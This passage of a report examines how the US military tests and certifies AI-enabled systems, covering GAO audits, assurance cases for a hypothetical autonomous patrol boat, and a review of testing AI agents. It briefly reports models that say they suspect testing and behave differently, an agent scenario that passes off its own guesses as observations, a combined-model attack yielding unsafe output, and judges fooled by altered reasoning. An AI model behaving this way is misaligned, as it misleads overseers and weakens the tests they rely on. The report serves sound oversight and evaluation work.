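The department's policies followed these practices mainly for software and urgent purchases, and mostly did not for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending. GAO also looked at eight programmes. Officials in nearly half said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, which determines what the government will buy and on what terms.

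That omission can delay testing when the government needs a developer's data. Air Force testers told GAO that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. If the patrol boat's developers retrain its steering policy every month, a year's delay would leave the testers 12 versions behind.

GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation would have required the Navy to describe in its test plans how it will get continuing feedback from users. The Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO answered that consulting operators about which tasks to test is different from agreeing to keep consulting them as the design changes.

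Agreement with GAO's recommendations may not lead to much change. The Air Force accepted the three recommendations GAO made to it but said existing policy already satisfied two of them, although GAO had reviewed that policy and found it inadequate. The Pentagon's test offices said they could not require early advice from testers until the acquisition office changed its policy, and the Navy said it would also wait for that change. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13 recommendations.

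The comparison with companies has limits, because a company can release a basic product and improve it after customers complain, whereas the first serious fault in an armed boat may kill someone. GAO also examined binding policies rather than guidebooks, so its ratings would not show whether a test team was already following better advice voluntarily.

The National Academies had reached a related conclusion in 2023, telling the Air Force that separate phases of developmental and operational testing don't suit AI that developers retrain while it is in service. A Pentagon white paper that year also proposed testing continuously from the moment the military identifies a need. By the time of GAO's 2025 audit, officials had drafted policy changes in that direction, but the department had not adopted the idea in policy or practice. Much of the written guidance, including the manual on testing AI-enabled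 systems and the two guidebooks for developmental testers, is newer than the National Academies report, so testers have better instructions than they did in 2023. However, the office that independently checks their work has far fewer people.

### Too few people for responsible AI

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. Its tasks include building trust in AI through rigorous testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, Oliverio reports. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month.

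The division writes guidance and tools, which the services and agencies have to apply. The department doesn't expect it to examine 378 systems closely, which three people could not do. The staff shortage is therefore more likely to delay shared methods than to stop a particular test. A council meant to resolve problems between these organisations did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the department fill the gaps in the workforce and define the council's responsibilities and how often it should meet.

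Some of the missing work appears in *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends turning broad principles such as "equitability" into measures that testers can apply. It also recommends that contracts identify which parts of a system use AI that is hard to test, so that nobody receives "hidden AI". With such a clause, the patrol boat's testers would know that its steering policy came from reinforcement learning, which they might not be able to tell from the outside.

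The study also proposes common, validated simulation tools, which would save each programme from building its own, but an error in a shared simulator could affect every programme's results. It suggests that safety rules for tests should reflect the lower risk to life when a vehicle has no crew. That is reasonable on an empty range, but off California in 2025 an uncrewed boat capsized its support boat and put the support boat's captain in the water. CNAS published its proposals two months before the cuts to the operational test office, and several of them depend on having enough skilled testers.

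### One office to buy drones and oversee their tests

On 29 June 2026, the day before GAO published its audit of the test office, Hegseth created a new office to manage most uncrewed systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the new office's head authority to direct their development and purchase, set safety certification standards, oversee operational tests and decide when a system is ready for mass production. The head can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The memo covers uncrewed surface vessels, so it would probably apply to the patrol boat. It excludes existing major programmes and the Navy's current medium-sized uncrewed vessel.

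A director with all these powers could see a pattern of faults across several drones, change the safety standard for all of them and stop deliveries without waiting for each service to agree. But the same director is responsible for fielding drones quickly, and the memo's guidance to supporting officials is that "speed of execution is paramount". Halting a drone would count against the director's own programme. The Pentagon's operational test office was meant to protect against this conflict of interest. The memo doesn't mention that office or give it a seat on the new director's executive board, although the memo cannot remove the office's legal duties.

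Three months later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous systems across the armed forces. The department hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The announcement does not mention a testing role for the command. DefenseScoop has described a proposed Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command with "special test and evaluation authorities", but it is unclear whether the new command will have them.

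The office created in June is leading the preparations, under the name Project Agincourt. One of its two leaders, the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, graduated from the Navy's test pilot school, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations". If Congress also puts the command in charge of operational testing, the same organisation could buy a drone, test it and use it in combat. That would conflict with the independence that the Pentagon has required of the services' operational testers since 1971.

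## How assurance cases join the evidence to a fielding decision

The official who decides whether to field the patrol boat may receive a statistical report, classifier scores, simulation results, a hazard analysis, records of sea trials and an audit. None of these alone shows that the boat is safe enough to patrol among ferries. An assurance case is a document that connects them. It states what must be true of the boat, lists the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports that statement.

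### Claims, evidence and argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of an assurance case. A claim states what must hold for the system to be acceptable, such as "the boat keeps clear of trawlers in this harbour". Evidence is what somebody has observed, such as 40 trawlers avoided in a trial. The argument explains why those 40 encounters justify a claim about next year's patrols. The argument is easy to leave out because it can seem obvious, and a file of claims and test reports may look complete even though nobody has checked whether the reports support the claims.

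*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process developed largely in the Pentagon's AI office. The process starts from a top-level claim that the system will do its job within a defined scope, throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. An assurance case divides this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The process doesn't set how much risk is acceptable.

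Testers produce data, and evaluators judge the data against criteria. Someone outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the system, and also weighs military need, cost and schedule. For the unarmed patrol boat, the navy's acquisition officials make that decision. They may field it despite a gap in the assurance case if the threat to the harbour is serious enough, but a good case lets them see which gap they are accepting.

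### A short case for the patrol boat

No finite number of trials can show that the boat will never collide with civilian traffic, so the navy's claim needs a maximum collision rate as well as an operating envelope. It might read: "Version 7 of the boat will collide with a civilian vessel on no more than 1 mission in 100,000 in the harbour approaches, in waves of up to one metre, with visibility of at least one kilometre and no more than three other vessels nearby."

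The argument for this rate excludes collisions that another vessel causes and relies on the boat's run-time monitor. Its premises are that the policy needs the monitor to intervene on at most 1 mission in 100, and that at most 1 in 1,000 of these interventions fails. The table gives one invented example of each kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Result | Inference the case needs |
|---|---|---|
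| Statistics | 299 missions at sea without a rescue | Missions in service will resemble these |
| Reserved data | The classifier finds 95 per cent of trawlers in photographs from unfamiliar harbours | Trawlers here look similar |
| Simulation | Testers provoke 2,995 rescues, and all succeed | **Weakest:** rescues needed in service will resemble the provoked ones |
| Hazard analysis | The team finds 30 unsafe actions and a safeguard for each | The team missed nothing important |
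| Live trials | In 40 crossings, passing distances are within 30 metres of the simulator's predictions | The simulator is as accurate at closer range |
| Operational trial | Sailors keep every radar within its specification for 30 nights | Maintenance will stay as good |
| Audit | Testers received the developer's data and reported every version they tried | The records are complete |

The first row also depends on the missions being independent and the software staying unchanged. The weakest inference is in the third row, because testers provoked those rescues by sending dangerous commands while the radar was working. In service, the policy may steer towards a wooden yacht because the radar barely detects it, and the monitor, which uses the same radar, will then not intervene.

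Let a be the share of missions on which the policy needs rescuing, b the share of ordinary rescues that fail, and q the share of dangerous situations in which a single cause defeats both the policy and the monitor. Then

collision rate = a[q + (1 − q)b]

The rate is 1 in 100,000 if q is zero, but it rises to about 1 in 2,000, roughly fifty times the limit, if q is 5 per cent.

Testing can't easily settle the value of q. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 rescues that arose naturally, none of them with a shared cause. A policy that needs rescuing once in 100 missions would produce that many only after almost 300,000 missions, as many as testers would need to prove the whole claim directly. Most of the support has to come from the design, for instance from giving the monitor its own thermal camera, or from a narrower envelope that excludes conditions in which the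 radar performs badly. The navy would learn more from a week of trials with wooden yachts than from another thousand provoked rescues.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater" and advises authors to record each one with their answer to it. The wooden yacht is one example, and the thermal camera might be the answer to it.

The guidebook also warns that assurance cases take a lot of time and money, and that overall confidence in them is hard to calculate. The case above needs all seven inferences to hold. In practice, an assessor would struggle to justify being 95 per cent sure of each one. Even an assessor who was that sure should be only 70 per cent sure that all seven hold, if the doubts about each are independent.

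In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculated confidence in a single claim, that an uncrewed aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline as it steers along a runway using a neural network and a wing-mounted camera. Their statistical model combines the latest image, the network's recent estimates and the aircraft's earlier positions to give the probability that the claim holds at each moment. Its estimate becomes less certain when an image is unlike those in its training data. The result could be used to warn an operator during a mission, but the data came from a flight simulator, and the claim doesn't cover obstacles on the runway.

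### Earning authority one task at a time

The guidebook describes task-based certification, which lets an official approve a system for one task at a time, much as a supervisor would a trainee, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole system at once. Testers break the mission into tasks, choose measures for each, and certify the system for the tasks it performs well enough. The patrol boat might first be approved to follow a route through water closed to other traffic, then to give way to a single vessel by day, and much later to patrol among ferries at night.

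Each certificate needs its own short case, with a narrower claim than a case for the full mission. The navy gets some use from the boat while testing continues, and it can withhold permission for any task that lacks good evidence.

The guidebook describes the resemblance to human qualifications as an advantage, because testers already know how those work. But the resemblance can mislead them. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and takes for granted abilities that nearly all people share, such as recognising a bus painted an unusual colour. A classifier may not have that ability, so a boat's success at one task is much weaker evidence about similar tasks than a person's would be. Licensing authorities also have decades of accident records that show how people drive after passing the test, while a new steering policy has no such history.

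Retraining a network for night patrols can damage its daytime behaviour, so an autonomous boat should repeat the tests for its existing certificates before it receives a new one. A boat certified for two separate tasks may also fail when it has to do both together, for example by returning to its route before a ferry has passed.

Unlike a driving licence, which covers one person, a software certificate covers every copy of the software. The navy therefore doesn't have to examine 50 boats separately, but any fault the examiner misses will be on all 50. A newly qualified coxswain who meets something strange can slow down and call for advice. The boat will do this only if its engineers gave it a way to recognise that it has left its operating envelope. Testers should treat this recognition as a separate task and certify it before any other.

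### AI agents in command systems

The patrol boat's assurance case is easier to write because the boat has a fixed set of sensors, a numbered software version and one mission. An AI agent may have none of these. It is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps. It chooses which databases to search and which tools to use, keeps notes, and may delegate parts of the work to other agents.

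In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a system of this kind called Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns remain about the power and governance of software agents.

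It is unclear which test procedures apply to Agent Network. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes generative AI, and its guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so Agent Network probably falls outside both.

Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing tests could justify in such systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document described what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on. A dozen interviews with specialists in testing, procurement and policy gave context for the documents. The researchers found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

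| Group | What existing tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | It invents new sequences of actions |
| | Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources |
| | Connections to other systems are fixed | It gains tools and helper agents after testing |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | An early difference changes every later step |
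| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict the whole | Agents act on text that other agents generate |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in | It works too fast, or changes too much, for the person to follow |

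Richard and colleagues argue that the weak point is the step from test to field. The test results may be accurate and the claims clear, yet the results no longer justify the claims because the system in service differs from the one tested. In one of their invented scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of nearby shipping for a naval task group. When the watch changes, it gives the new officer its own guesses along with real observations, without distinguishing between them. Those stored guesses affect what the agent does next, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software.

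In another scenario, an agent proposes moving two military units. One move shifts a maintenance team between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one.

Testing agents separately can miss faults that appear when they work together. The review cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone had complied with fewer than 3 per cent of the requests. The experiment was a deliberate attack and did not involve a command system, but it shows that components that score well separately can still be unsafe together. Some frontier language models also produce text saying they suspect they are being tested,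 as Help Net Security reported of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. This makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour in service.

### Ten narrower claims

The review found no support in published practice for broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. It proposes ten narrower claims that testers might still support if the methods mature. The table pairs each claim with one of the review's suggested methods.

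| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared envelope |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | Review of every step |
| A check against written rules precedes any high-consequence action | A program that blocks forbidden actions |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory |
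| They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Runs with one item of memory altered |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information in time | Tests for traces of withdrawn information |
| Testers have re-established confidence in the parts for the whole | The same scenarios with the agents arranged differently |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages |
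| They can trace a failure to its origin and follow how errors spread | Planted errors |
| They can detect new abilities or goals that arise from the combination | Monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour |

Few of these methods are ready to support a fielding decision. For example, reviewing every step of thousands of runs takes so long that researchers have tried using another language model as the judge. In one study the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to sorting cases for human attention than to certification.

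The ten claims cover the first three groups of assumptions. The review offers none for supervisability, because that would require research on human operators and a stable record of the agent's performance to judge their trust against. This gap matters for Agent Network because the Department of War relies on commanders to stay in charge of every decision, and the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also formally in charge.

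The review has important limits. It used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and formal documents often leave out what experienced testers do in practice. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Above all, the team ran no experiments. It inferred from the design of agents that existing tests would mislead, but did not measure how far test results differ from results in service.

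The inference is strongest where the mechanism is simple. For example, if an agent's memory affects its decisions and grows every day, a version number can't fully identify the system that testers examined. Nobody knows how much this matters in practice. The review suggests keeping a frozen copy of the agent as tested, feeding it a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs, and recording how often their decisions differ, which would help to measure the effect.

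The conclusions apply only partly to the patrol boat, because the review excluded rule-based systems and conventional machine learning. A steering policy with frozen weights and no stored memory changes only when it is retrained, and its sensors are known in advance.

### When kinds of evidence conflict

Suppose the boat's classifier finds 95 per cent of trawlers in reserved photographs, but in an operational trial the boat fails to give way to 8 of 20 trawlers. Testers should first check that both results concern the same software version and that the difference isn't due to chance. If the classifier missed 5 per cent of trawlers and everything else worked, eight or more failures in 20 independent encounters would happen about three times in a million. Three or more would happen in about one such trial in 13, so three failures would hardly conflict with the photograph results.

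The next step is to run the sensor recordings from the eight failures through the classifier. Without recordings, the testers may never find the cause. If the classifier mislabels the trawlers, the photographs didn't represent this harbour, and the 95 per cent score is weak evidence of how the classifier performs there. If the labels are right, the fault lies later, perhaps in a steering policy that responds too slowly or in a label that arrives after the boat should have turned.

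Until they do, the mission result should decide any claim about the mission. Averaging it with the classifier's score makes no sense because the two measure different things. A good component score can show where the fault probably isn't, but it can't make up for the boat's failure to give way.

The more realistic test doesn't always take priority. If a simulated search finds a collision that never occurred in 20 sea trials, those trials may not have included the conditions that cause it. Testers should recreate the encounter at sea with a safe margin, or show that the simulator was wrong. Until then, the navy can exclude those conditions from the envelope.

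People can nearly always find a reason to dismiss an inconvenient failure. The team might blame a dirty lens for the eight missed trawlers, and could be right. A fair test of that explanation, before anyone accepts it, is to agree on a pass mark, clean the lens and run 20 new encounters.

A system can also pass separate reviews that all miss the same hazard. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes a security review of its ordinary software and a safety review of its mechanical parts, but neither team checks whether a slightly altered image could make the robot move dangerously. An assurance case can expose this sort of gap if someone writes down the claim that altered images will not cause dangerous movement, because the claim will have no supporting evidence.

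### Do authors look only for confirmation?

A serious objection to assurance cases is that developers begin with the conclusion. They want approval, so they choose the claims and collect evidence that supports them. The Department of Defense guidebook unintentionally encourages this by defining the method as making a "compelling and valid case" that a system is safe. Under the process that Kapusta and colleagues propose, developers set the rules for review and acceptance, and keep working on the case until someone accepts it. Some of that work will improve the system, but the rest may improve only the document. A case revised enough times may also be accepted by luck, just as a system retrained repeatedly may pass a test by luck.

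In 2006 a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the case.

One reply is to have an independent team attack the case. Its members should receive the raw data and the records of failed versions, and their careers should not depend on the boat's approval. Formal independence isn't enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised. A good review also requires time and expertise, and the Pentagon's operational test office has less of both since its staff cuts.

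Authors can also state their own doubts, as the guidebook advises. This makes it harder to hide a weakness the whole team knows about, though authors may list only doubts they can easily answer. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the list with the hazard analysis and every surprise recorded in the trials. If the boat once lost track of a wooden yacht and the case doesn't mention it, the reviewer has good reason to distrust the rest of the case.

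A sound case can also go out of date, and expiry dates address this weakness. Asaadi and colleagues point out that changes to a learned system can invalidate a case that officials have already accepted. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. Richard and colleagues would give the remaining uncertainty defined expiry conditions and a named owner, so that officials keep revisiting the decision to field a system.

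For the patrol boat, the evidence from the 299 missions would expire when the developers retrain the policy. The photographs might expire after a year, or sooner if monitoring in service shows a change in traffic. Evidence about an agent with a growing memory would also need limits based on time or measured behaviour, because the agent's version number may stay the same while its behaviour changes. Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues list as a main unsolved problem.

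The navy should also decide, before it fields the boat, what happens when evidence reaches its expiry date. When the evidence for night patrols lapses, the boat could lose its night certificate and keep the one for daytime. The navy should keep enough crewed boats to take over the night patrols. If it has already sold them, officials will be under great pressure to extend the date.
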